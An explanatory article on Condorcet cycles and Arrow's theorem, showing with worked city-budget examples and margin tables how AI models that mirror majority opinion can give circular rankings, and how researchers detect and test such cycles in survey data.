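# Condorcet cycles in majority preferences and in AI models that mirror public opinion

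## What majority preference is and how it can run in a circle

A Condorcet cycle is a set of options in which each beats the next by a majority and the last beats the first. In the smallest case, most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Every person may still rank the three in a consistent order, since the circle appears only when their preferences are combined. The pattern is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785, and it became one of the founding problems of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into a collective decision. If an AI model is built to answer as the majority of a population would, and that population's majority preferences run in a circle, the model's answers will too.

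### Rankings and majorities

A ranking puts options in order from best to worst. This requires transitive preferences, meaning that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is also preferred to C. Economists usually treat transitivity as part of what makes a person's preferences rational, but majority preference can run in a circle even if every individual's preferences are transitive.

The pairwise majority is whichever of two options more people prefer when only those two are compared. The margin is the share of people who prefer the first option minus the share who prefer the second. A 60% to 40% split gives a margin of 20 percentage points, and the reverse split gives minus 20.

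Majority rule has a strong claim to be the right way to get one answer from a divided population when there are only two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: it gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of vote in the right direction, so that a single switched vote breaks a tie. But majority rule runs into difficulties when there is a third option.

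With three or more options, the natural candidate for "what the majority wants" is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in pairwise majority comparisons. Some authors also use the term for an option that ties with a rival but loses to none. The stricter usage is more convenient because it allows at most one winner, though there may be none.

### Three voters, three majorities

The standard example has three voters. Voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C. Voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

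| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Voters 1 and 3 | Voter 2 | A |
| B or C | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | B |
| C or A | Voters 2 and 3 | Voter 1 | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Whichever option is chosen, two of the three voters prefer the one that beats it. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and the majority preferences do not form a ranking. The same cycle would occur if each voter stood for a third of a country.

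The top cycle, also called the Smith set, is the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside the set. In the example, it contains all three options. If a fourth option, D, is added and every voter puts it last, the top cycle is still A, B and C. The majority rejects D but has no consistent ranking of the other three. If every voter puts D first instead, D is the Condorcet winner and forms the top cycle by itself, though A, B and C still form a cycle below it. A Condorcet winner therefore settles which option comes first but doesn't guarantee a full ranking, so anyone who needs a whole list of priorities also has to check for cycles among the other options.

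### Why consistent people can form an inconsistent group

In the table, "the majority" is a different pair of voters in each comparison, although the phrase "the majority prefers" makes it sound like one person. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Only voter 1 belongs to both of the first two majorities, so only voter 1 must prefer A to C to be consistent, and voter 1 does. Voter 3 prefers A to B but not B to C, and voter 2 prefers B to C but not A to B, so both can prefer C to A without contradicting themselves.

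The same reasoning gives a general bound. If a share p of the population prefers A to B and a share q prefers B to C, then at least p + q − 1 must hold both preferences and therefore prefer A to C. If p and q are both two thirds, this guarantees only that one third prefer A to C, which is the share in the example. To guarantee a majority for A over C, p and q must add up to more than 1.5, as they do if both exceed 75%. Below that total, a cycle is possible but not inevitable.

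There is also a limit on how lopsided a cycle can be. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so average support across the steps cannot exceed two thirds, and at least one of the three majorities must have a margin of a third or less. *The French Connection*, by Barnett, translates a passage in which Condorcet likewise observed that such contradictions cannot arise if each majority has to lead by a third. The three-voter example is exactly at the limit. If polls seemed to show a three-way circle with 70% support at every step, the respondents probably did not hold consistent rankings, or the polls had reached different populations.

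### Condorcet's example and what became of it

In his own example, Condorcet imagined 60 voters, of whom 23 put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. In the first version, C beats A by 37 to 23 and beats B by 41 to 19, while B beats A by 35 to 25. The majorities form a ranking of C, then B, then A, and C is the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first places.

He then changed only the rankings below first place. All 23 supporters of A now prefer B to C. Of the 19 supporters of B, 17 prefer C to A, and of the 18 supporters of C, 10 prefer A to B. A now beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. These majorities form a cycle even though the margins are unequal and ten of the 60 voters hold rankings that agree with only one of the three majorities. Both electorates have the same first-choice counts, so telling them apart requires knowing how people rank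 the options they like less. First choices are enough only when more than half the people share one, because that option then beats every rival.

According to Barnett, the discovery did not much trouble Condorcet. He took a contradictory result as a sign of uncertainty in the voters' opinions and described a procedure for choosing a winner anyway, though later readers found it obscure. His work on voting was then forgotten. The same happened to the work of Ramon Llull, who had proposed pairwise majority voting in the thirteenth century, and of Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), who returned to the subject in the nineteenth. Barnett quotes the historian Iain McLean, who describes the theory as "discovered four times and lost three times". It has remained known since the Scottish economist Duncan Black published on the problem in 1948 and the American economist Kenneth Arrow in 1950. *Duncan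 Black and group decision-making* (Igersheim, 2025) reconstructs the long dispute between them over who deserved the credit.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether a cleverer method could succeed where pairwise majorities fail. His 1950 paper, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, introduced the problem with a community of three people who hold the three circular rankings and must choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war. He thought real policy choices could take this form too, and pointed to education proposals then before Congress, where the options were no federal aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

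Arrow's answer, in its now standard form, is that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet five conditions together when there are three or more options and a finite number of people, at least two. The method must work whatever rankings people have. It must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference regardless of what the others think. Finally, the group's preference between two options must depend only on how people compare those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In his 1950 version, instead of the unanimity condition, Arrow required that an option not lose ground by rising in people's rankings and that no group preference be fixed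 in advance.

Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except the second. Other methods fail different conditions. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a person's ranking and adds them up, always produces a ranking, but the order of A and B can change because people have moved C. The theorem covers only methods that use just the order of people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) points out that methods that ask people to grade the options have more information and can escape the theorem.

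People have long argued about how much this matters for democracy. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, while others reply that it is unreasonable to expect a voting method to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. The theorem shows that some combinations of individual rankings cause trouble for any given method, but not how often those combinations arise. Arrow himself added that "the paradox need not occur", and whether it does depends on what people actually prefer.

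### What a missing ranking means for a model that follows opinion

An opinion-matching model is an AI model steered or trained to give answers that reflect the distribution of opinion, or the majority opinion, in a population. If it follows the majority, it picks whichever of two policies more of that population would pick. There are several ways to get a model to do this, but the differences between them don't matter here because the difficulty lies in the opinions.

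Suppose a city council wants such a model to help it choose among three uses for a budget, and the city's residents divide as the three voters do. The model's answer for each pair then matches majority opinion, but no option beats both of the others. If the council compares A with B and then the winner with C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, B wins the first round and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins the first round and then loses to B. The option left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of the questions chooses the policy, and can still truthfully say that the majority preferred it in the final comparison.

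In 1954 the economist James Buchanan questioned why a group should have a consistent ranking at all, arguing that Arrow had applied a property of individual choice to collective choice without justification. Arrow later replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that transitivity makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. That reply seems to apply well to the council, which presumably does not want its budget to depend on the order of its questions.

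Other theorists have gone further and defended cycles. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, note an argument that cycles protect minorities against the tyranny of the majority, because when every winner can be beaten, nobody has to lose permanently. This is reasonable for a legislature that will vote again next year, but less helpful to someone who wants to know now which policy or value should come first and will act on the answer.

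Researchers disagree about how common cycles are. Barbaro and Kurella examined survey data on 253 elections in 59 countries and found no robust case, which they connect with the fact that people's preferences over parties mostly follow ideology rather than being random. But in theoretical work going back to Charles Plott in 1967 and Richard McKelvey in the 1970s, cycles are the normal condition when options differ on several issues at once, because a Condorcet winner then requires a balance of opinion so exact that a large population would have it only by luck. These positions conflict less directly than they seem to, because the elections involve a handful of parties or candidates that voters can often place from left to right, while the theory concerns options that can vary freely in several respects. How likely cycles are for an opinion-matching model therefore depends largely on whether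 the policies and values in its questions are more like those parties and candidates or the options in the theory.

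## How a model that mirrors majorities comes to rank options in a circle

An AI model can reflect public opinion by giving the majority's answer to each question, by drawing each answer at random in proportion to the number of people who hold it, or by answering every question as the same member of the population would. All three approaches are reasonable, but they give very different results when majority preferences form a cycle.

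### Three policies and three groups of residents

Suppose a city council has money for one of three policies: apprenticeships for school leavers (A), free buses (B) or longer clinic hours (C). The residents fall into three groups.

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Apprenticeships | Buses | Clinics |
| 35% | Buses | Clinics | Apprenticeships |
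| 25% | Clinics | Apprenticeships | Buses |

Apprenticeships beat buses by 65% to 35%, because the groups of 40% and 25% both prefer them. Buses beat clinics by 75% to 25%, and clinics beat apprenticeships by 60% to 40%. The margins are 30, 50 and 20 percentage points, so a slightly different poll would be unlikely to reverse any of these results. The winning options average two-thirds support across the three comparisons, the highest possible in a three-option cycle when each person's ranking is consistent.

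### Giving the majority answer

A model that always gives the majority answer recommends apprenticeships over buses, buses over clinics, and clinics over apprenticeships. This cycle isn't due to chance, and better information about the residents doesn't remove it, because the more accurately the model predicts each majority, the more reliably it reproduces the cycle.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that a model should return the response that a majority puts first, and more generally the Condorcet winner if one exists. It acknowledges that a cycle leaves no such winner, and it favours methods that choose partly at random. In practice, many prominent systems reduce people's judgements of a model's responses to the majority's choice before training on them, and treat the size of the majority as noise, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern,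 Micha and colleagues, 2026).

Models can also give a single answer when their developers wanted variety. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the 70% option in all 200 calls, and when they swapped the probabilities, it switched to the other option. They then gave the model descriptions of people and asked it to answer survey questions as each person, 50 times per combination of person and question. In 57% of the combinations, the answer never changed. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seems to be part of the cause, since the tuned version sampled less accurately than the untuned version in all three model families they compared.

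*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examines survey questions asked in many countries. In 56.8% of the combinations of question and country, the most popular answer had no more than 60% support. A model that gives only the most popular answer in those cases leaves out the views of at least 40% of respondents.

However, the model gives its own most likely answer, which may differ from the real majority's. Its mistakes can therefore hide a cycle as well as create one. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that residents prefer apprenticeships to clinics but gets the other two comparisons right, its answers rank apprenticeships first, buses second and clinics third.

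### Drawing each answer in proportion to opinion

A model that samples its answers would choose apprenticeships over buses 65% of the time. If it draws its answer to each comparison independently, the chance that the three answers follow the majority's cycle is 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.60, or about 29%. The chance that they form the opposite cycle is 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 3.5%, so about 33% of sets of answers are cyclic.

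The other sets are consistent. About 45% of all sets match the ranking of one of the three groups, but 22% give a ranking that nobody in the city holds, such as buses, then apprenticeships, then clinics. This happens because each answer in effect comes from a different resident, independently of the other answers.

A model that samples each answer independently, in proportion to public opinion, can produce a cycle even when the population's majorities have none. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer A to C. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but if the model answers each of the three questions once, its answers form a cycle 22% of the time. One cyclic set of answers is therefore weak evidence of a cycle in the population. To find the majorities, a user would have to repeat each question many times and count the answers.

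Developers can train models to sample answers in roughly the right proportions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four models further on people's responses to three large opinion surveys. Three of them began with too little variety in their answers on every survey. After about 3,000 examples, the variety of answers to a typical question was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. This measure covers one question at a time, so a model could do well on it and still combine answers across questions in ways that no respondent would.

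Another possibility is to ask the model how opinion splits and then draw answers from that split with a random number generator. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes evidence that the distribution a model states is usually closer to human opinion than the probabilities behind its own answers. Jang and colleagues found the same on 100 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. The distributions GPT-4o described were less than half as far from the real results as those they got by adding up its answers on behalf of 100 different people. Drawing from an accurate description would make the answers as varied as people's, but if each question were drawn separately, the answers would still form a cycle a third of the time in the example.

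### Answering as one respondent throughout

If the model instead picks one resident at random for each user and answers every question as that person, its answers to that user are never cyclic, because the resident's ranking isn't. But different users get different advice. Of every 100 users, about 40 would be told that apprenticeships come first, 35 buses and 25 clinics, and none of them would see any sign that the city as a whole has no consistent ranking.

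Researchers build "digital twins" of this kind, which use a person's past answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) instructs the model to answer as the person described and to stay consistent with that person's earlier answers. The simulator in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) answers all the new questions for one respondent in a single call, which should make it easier to keep the answers consistent with each other.

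Real twins are imperfect, so the guarantee against cycles is weaker in practice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,058 Americans for which accuracy on individual answers was about 72%, or 88% after allowing for how often people change their own answers when asked again. If a twin got 28% of two-way comparisons wrong and its errors were independent, its answers to the three comparisons among three options would be cyclic 0.28 × 0.72, or about 20%, of the time, even for a person with a consistent ranking. Real errors are probably not independent, and the 72% covers many kinds of question, so the true figure could be quite different. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) finds that simulated respondents are least accurate on questions where people's answers vary most, which are the questions where a cycle is possible. A developer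 can avoid the problem by asking the twin for one complete ranking and reading every comparison off it.

The council could run the model as many different residents and add up the results, a method that *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls emulation. If the simulated residents are accurate, this recovers the majorities of 65%, 75% and 60% and the cycle they form. But accurate totals don't show that the model is simulating people. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) compared panels of simulated respondents with asking the same model directly what share of the population would choose each option. The direct question, which involved no simulated people, had an average error of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the panels. A model could likewise report the city's three majorities correctly without having a ranking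 for any resident.

### Cycles among packages of policies

Cycles can also arise without a question that has three rival options. Suppose the council must decide whether to build a tram line and whether to build a stadium, and could build both. Voter 1 values the tram at +3 and the stadium at −1, voter 2 values them at −1 and +3, and voter 3 values each at −1. If each voter's view of one project doesn't depend on whether the other goes ahead, the value of a package to that voter is the sum of the values of its parts.

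| Package | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both projects | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Tram alone | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Stadium alone | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Voters 2 and 3 oppose the tram, and voters 1 and 3 oppose the stadium, so a model that gives the majority answer on each issue rejects both. But voters 1 and 2 each prefer building both projects to building neither, because each gains 3 from one project and loses only 1 from the other. A majority would therefore replace the model's recommendation with both projects. Voters 1 and 3 would then drop the stadium, since they prefer the tram alone to both projects, and voters 2 and 3 would drop the tram, which brings the council back to building neither.

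The answers to the two yes-or-no questions aren't enough to detect this. Suppose voter 1's values were +1 and −3 and voter 2's were −3 and +1. Each voter's answers would stay the same, but all three voters would prefer having neither project to having both, and having neither would be the Condorcet winner. The two cases differ only in how much voters 1 and 2 care about each project.

Schwartz (1977), in *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading*, showed that if some package is unbeaten, separate votes on each issue must choose it as long as voters don't trade votes. The reasoning is short when views on one issue don't depend on the others and there are no ties. Any package other than the one chosen issue by issue goes against the majority on at least one issue. Reversing that one decision gives a package that a majority prefers, so every other package loses to something. The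 issue-by-issue package is thus the only possible Condorcet winner, and if any other package beats it, there is no Condorcet winner and the packages in the top cycle defeat each other in a circle. (The spatial theorems about options that differ on several issues concern how easily this happens.)

With three or more issues, a majority can reject the package formed by voting on each issue separately, even when people care equally about every issue. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) gives an example with five voters and three measures. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each want a different measure and oppose the other two, while voters 4 and 5 want all three. Each measure passes by three votes to two, but voters 1, 2 and 3 would all rather have none of the measures than all three. This is Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters would prefer to reverse all the decisions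 together.

*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if either the majorities on the separate issues average at least three quarters of the voters or any two voters disagree on less than about 41% of the issues. Both guarantees assume that voters give every issue the same weight. Without that assumption, much larger majorities may not be enough. For example, if ten measures are each worth +10 to a different 6% of the population and −1 to everyone else, each measure fails by 94% to 6%. Yet 60% of people gain 10 and lose 9 from the full set, so they prefer all ten to none. Equal weights are also unrealistic. The 2025 paper on Anscombe's paradox cites a 2023 Pew survey which found that supporters of the two main American parties differed greatly in which issues they thought important.

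*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a related mismatch, Ostrogorski's paradox, in which most voters support one party although a majority disagrees with it on most issues. A model that follows majorities could correctly answer both that the public prefers that party's programme to its rival's and that the public prefers the rival's position on most issues.

The difference between separate judgements and packages could matter in a real project, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people each ranked four possible responses to a series of prompts, and the company used their shared preferences to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles, and that it did not check the final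 proposals with them. Its staff decided which changes to adopt, so the document was not just a list of majority decisions. But even if every rule in such a document had majority support, a majority might still prefer a different document.

Current steering methods may also lose information about which opinions go together. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) steered models towards ten demographic groups and compared their answers with the World Values Survey on 193 questions. Training a model on text from each group matched the real answers to individual questions more closely than instructing it to speak as a member of the group. Instructing it did slightly better at reproducing which answers go together across groups, but neither method did this well. A council could therefore have a model that accurately predicts support for the tram and for the stadium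 separately, and still learn little from it about support for the pair.

### What a user sees

Each answer from a model that follows majorities can be correct on its own, and the user may never notice a cycle. Choosing among three policies by elimination takes only two questions, so the user never asks for the third comparison, which would reveal the cycle. The table shows what happens in the running example when the council asks about two policies and then compares the winner with the third.

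| First question | Compared with the winner | Choice if the model gives majority answers | Choice if the model samples each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeships or buses | Clinics | Clinics | Clinics 48%, apprenticeships 26%, buses 26% |
| Buses or clinics | Apprenticeships | Apprenticeships | Apprenticeships 59%, buses 26%, clinics 15% |
| Clinics or apprenticeships | Buses | Buses | Buses 59%, apprenticeships 26%, clinics 15% |

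If the model always gives the majority's answer, the last policy to enter wins, as in the three-voter example, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner. Sampling the answers reduces this power but leaves much of it, since clinics are still about three times as likely to win if they enter last as if they enter earlier. If the model answers every question as the same resident, that resident's favourite wins in any order, which gives apprenticeships a 40% chance of winning, buses 35% and clinics 25%.

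Someone who controls the order of the comparisons can even get a result that everybody likes less than another available option. Suppose a fourth option, D, offers the same hours as the clinic plan, C, but from a worse contractor, and every resident ranks it immediately below C. The council first compares buses with C, and buses win. Apprenticeships then beat buses by 65% to 35%. Finally, D beats apprenticeships by 60% to 40%, because D does as well against apprenticeships as C would. A majority backed the winner at each step, but the council ends up with D when every resident prefers C.

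The same problem appears when a user compares every option with a fixed baseline, such as the current policy. If the baseline is apprenticeships, clinics rank first and buses last. If it is buses, apprenticeships rank first and clinics last. If it is clinics, buses rank first and apprenticeships last. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly found that when one language model judged other models' answers against those of a fixed competitor, the final ranking depended on which competitor the researchers had chosen. Part of the cause there was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Asking each question with the options in both orders reduces this bias, but it cannot remove a cycle that comes from the residents' own preferences.

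How much the order matters in practice depends on what the model is choosing between. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses knock-out rounds to pick one of several candidate solutions to a problem, with the majority of a set of automated checks deciding each match. A strong candidate could lose a difficult early match, but this was rarely a concern in the experiments. This suggests that order matters little for problems with a correct answer, where the checks should mostly favour the same solutions. It is much weaker evidence about policies, where people may disagree because they want different things.

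Repeating the questions is a poor way to find a cycle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Rank?* that a method can contradict itself within one set of comparisons and still give almost the same final ranking every time, or be perfectly consistent within each set and give a new ranking every time. A model that follows majorities can show the first pattern, and a model that speaks as a random resident can show the second. Their tests used language models to decide which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority, so the contradictions came from the models' own judgements rather than from public opinion. Llama was the most consistent within a set of comparisons, while Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues warn that when the judgements contain cycles, a person's place in the queue depends on arbitrary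 details of how the contradictions are resolved.

Asking the model for a full ranking at once doesn't help either. Halpern and colleagues note that any fixed choice has to break a cycle somewhere, and training on pooled comparisons or applying a formal voting rule only determines where. In the running example, the ranking apprenticeships, buses, clinics overrides the 60% who prefer clinics to apprenticeships. The ranking buses, clinics, apprenticeships overrides the 65% who prefer apprenticeships to buses, and the ranking clinics, apprenticeships, buses overrides the 75% who prefer buses to clinics. A user who sees only the ranking can't tell which majority it overrides.

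## How to build the table of majorities, find cycles and test them for noise

To find out whether a population's majority preferences form a cycle, a researcher needs the balance of opinion on every pair of options. The steps are to collect preferences, put the margins in a table, count each option's wins, and check whether any cycle remains after allowing for plausible errors in the sample and in people's answers. If a language model supplied the answers, the researcher also needs to check their consistency, because models give inconsistent answers that can look just like a majority cycle.

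### Choosing what to ask people

Textbook majority rule uses everyone's preference between every pair of options. Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002) point out in *On the model dependence of majority preference relations* that hardly any election or survey collects this, so researchers usually have to reconstruct the majorities from less complete data.

Asking each person for a full ranking comes closest. One answer covers every pair, and since each ranking is consistent, any cycle must come from combining people's rankings. But if the form doesn't allow ties, people with no view on two options have to invent a preference. If they tend to follow the printed order, that order will affect the margins, so it helps to shuffle the options for each respondent. Many people will also rank only a few favourites. It is reasonable to assume they prefer those to everything they left out, but not to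 assume any order among the rest.

When the list of options is long, rating them is easier than ranking them. Barbaro and Kurella used post-election surveys in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They treated a higher rating as a preference and equal ratings as indifference. They cite German data in which orders derived from ratings closely matched the rankings people gave directly. However, a coarse scale produces many ties, and the analyst has to decide how to treat missing ratings. Barbaro and Kurella placed an unrated party below every rated one, which counts against little-known options. Filling in the party's median rating instead made no meaningful difference to how often cycles appeared, although such a choice can change which party wins.

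A researcher can also ask different people about different pairs. This keeps the task short, and a missing answer affects only one pair. But people with no preference will guess unless the question lets them say they have none. Each margin also comes from a different sample, and nobody's full ranking is known.

If the same people compare several pairs, some will give cyclic answers, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, 98 people compared three options in pairs, and 6.1% gave cyclic answers in one series of questions and 8.1% in another. In the framework of Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2002), such people count like anyone else, so each one adds to the majority at every step of their cycle. If 8% of respondents gave the same cycle, they would add 8 percentage points to all three margins, enough to create a majority cycle among options that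 are otherwise nearly tied.

### Filling in the margin table

Suppose the residents in the running example rated the three policies from 0 to 10, and everyone in a group gave the same ratings.

| Share of residents | Apprenticeships | Buses | Clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 35% | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 25% | 7 | 2 | 8 |

If every difference counts as a preference, these ratings give the same three rankings as before. The margins, in percentage points, are as follows.

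| | Against apprenticeships | Against buses | Against clinics | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeships | – | +30 | −20 | 1 |
| Buses | −30 | – | +50 | 1 |
| Clinics | +20 | −50 | – | 1 |

A positive number means the option in that row wins. Each margin appears twice with opposite signs, so n options require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 options.

People who are indifferent stay in the total but add to neither side, so one option can beat another without the support of half the population. The *Electronic supplementary material to 'On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox'*, by Barbaro and Kurella (2025), gives an example from the Netherlands in 2017. Of 938 respondents, 309 preferred the centrist party D66 to the green party GroenLinks, 274 preferred GroenLinks, and 355 had no recorded preference. D66 won with the support of a third of respondents, by a margin of 3.7 percentage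 points.

### Counting cycles from wins

Once the table is complete, a short formula gives the number of cycles of three. If there are no ties, any three options either form a cycle, in which each beats one of the others, or include one option that beats the other two. An option with w wins beats both of the others in C(w,2) = w(w − 1)/2 sets of three, because any two of the options it beats form such a set with it. The total number of sets is C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. Subtracting the sets that have a winner leaves the cyclic ones:

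number of cyclic triples = C(n,3) − the sum of C(w,2) over all options

The running example has one set of three options, and each option has one win, so the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1. If the majorities formed a ranking, the options would have two, one and zero wins, and the formula would give 1 − 1 = 0.

Counting sets of three is enough because, without ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle, so repeating it leaves a cycle of three.

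This reasoning fails if there are ties. Suppose four voters have the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three votes to one, but A ties with C and B ties with D. The four options form a cycle although no three of them do. If the table contains ties, a researcher can't rely on the formula and has to look for longer cycles too.

To compare tables of different sizes, Pokharel and colleagues use the coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith devised for judges who compare things in pairs. It is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible, which for n options is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A table without cycles scores 1. In a large table, at most about a quarter of the triples can be cyclic, and tossing a coin for every pair makes a quarter of them cyclic on average,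 so a score near 0 means the majorities are no more consistent than coin tosses. If pairs are missing at random, the share of cyclic triples among those with all three pairs present is an unbiased estimate of the share in the full table.

### Telling a cycle from the absence of a winner

Liu and colleagues give an example of a cycle below a Condorcet winner, shown here with new letters for the options. Each number is the percentage of people who prefer the row's option to the column's.

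| | A | B | C | D | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51 | 46 | 47 | 1 |
| B | 49 | – | 51 | 48 | 1 |
| C | 54 | 49 | – | 49 | 1 |
| D | 53 | 52 | 51 | – | 3 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but D beats all three. The four options form four sets of three, and D's three wins account for C(3,2) = 3 of them, so the formula gives one cyclic triple. Studies differ on whether they count a case like this. Barbaro and Kurella, for example, classify an election as showing Condorcet's paradox only if cyclic majorities leave it without a winner.

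You can find the top cycle by starting with the option that has the most wins, adding every option that beats or ties with it, then every option that beats or ties with one of those, and so on until there is nothing left to add. This works even if some pairs are tied. In the table above, the process stops at D. In the running example, it can start with apprenticeships, then add clinics, which beat apprenticeships, and then buses, which beat clinics.

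Setting the top cycle aside and repeating the process on the remaining options gives the next group, and so on. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, this divides the options into groups in exactly one way. Each group is either a single option or a set whose members form a cycle, and every option in an earlier group beats every option in a later one. Here D comes first, followed by A, B and C as a group that the majorities don't rank any further.

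### Testing whether the cycle is real

Two of the three margins in the cycle among A, B and C are only 2 percentage points. In a random survey of 1,000 people, a margin that small has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about 3 points, so sampling error alone could easily have produced the cycle.

The usual test is the bootstrap, which resamples the respondents. A computer draws people at random from the survey, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. It then recalculates the table and records whether there is a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella did this 10,000 times for each election. Drawing whole respondents rather than single answers matters because a person's views on different pairs are connected.

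Suppose a survey of 20 residents in the running example finds eight, seven and five people in the three groups. The survey shows a cycle, and so does any resample in which every group makes up less than half. Only about 62% of resamples meet this condition, so the evidence for a cycle is weak. With 100 respondents in the same proportions, about 97% of resamples do.

Several narrow margins don't necessarily make a cycle likely. In the Dutch data, D66 beats the conservative VVD by 15 respondents and the VVD beats GroenLinks by 8. If both results were reversed while D66 still beat GroenLinks, there would be a cycle. If the two reversals were independent, they would occur together in about 10% of resamples. But 253 of the 327 people who prefer the VVD to D66 also prefer it to GroenLinks, so a resample that helps the VVD against D66 tends to help it against GroenLinks too. A calculation from the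 published counts that allows for this gives about 3%. Barbaro and Kurella's illustration makes a cycle seem even less likely, because it adds 16 hypothetical respondents who would all need the one ranking that helps reverse both results.

Resampling doesn't account for careless or approximate ratings, so Barbaro and Kurella also added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to each rating and recalculated the results, again 10,000 times per election. This breaks every tie, and it reverses a one-point difference about 15% of the time and a two-point difference less than 1% of the time. In the running example, it would make some residents in the first group prefer buses to apprenticeships and some in the third group prefer apprenticeships to clinics. On average, the margin of apprenticeships over buses would fall from 30 to 18 percentage points and that of clinics over apprenticeships from 20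 to 13, so the cycle would remain.

Neither test helps if the survey reached too many people of one kind. Giving more weight to respondents from under-represented groups corrects for this. In Barbaro and Kurella's unweighted samples, Peru's 2011 presidential election was the only one in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner, and that cycle disappeared when they applied such weights. Weights can also reveal a cycle that the raw sample hides, so reporting results both with and without them is useful.

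### How the treatment of ratings can decide the result

So far, any difference in ratings has counted as a preference. Suppose instead that a one-point difference is too small to show a preference. The first group of residents is then indifferent between apprenticeships and buses, which it rated 9 and 8, and the third group is indifferent between clinics and apprenticeships, which it rated 8 and 7.

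| Comparison | Every difference counts | One-point differences count as ties |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeships or buses | Apprenticeships, 65% to 35% | Buses, 35% to 25% |
| Buses or clinics | Buses, 75% to 25% | Buses, 75% to 25% |
| Clinics or apprenticeships | Clinics, 60% to 40% | Apprenticeships, 40% to 35% |

The cycle disappears and buses become the Condorcet winner, although nobody's ratings have changed. The cycle had survived the test with random errors, and surveying more people wouldn't settle which treatment is right. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman warn that the majorities inferred from survey data "may critically depend" on how researchers assume preferences work. They report this for data from approval voting, where people mark every option they find acceptable, and from "feeling thermometers", which ask how warmly people feel about each option. A researcher who finds a cycle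 in ratings should repeat the analysis with different thresholds for what counts as a preference. If the cycle appears under only one threshold, it may come from the method rather than from public opinion.

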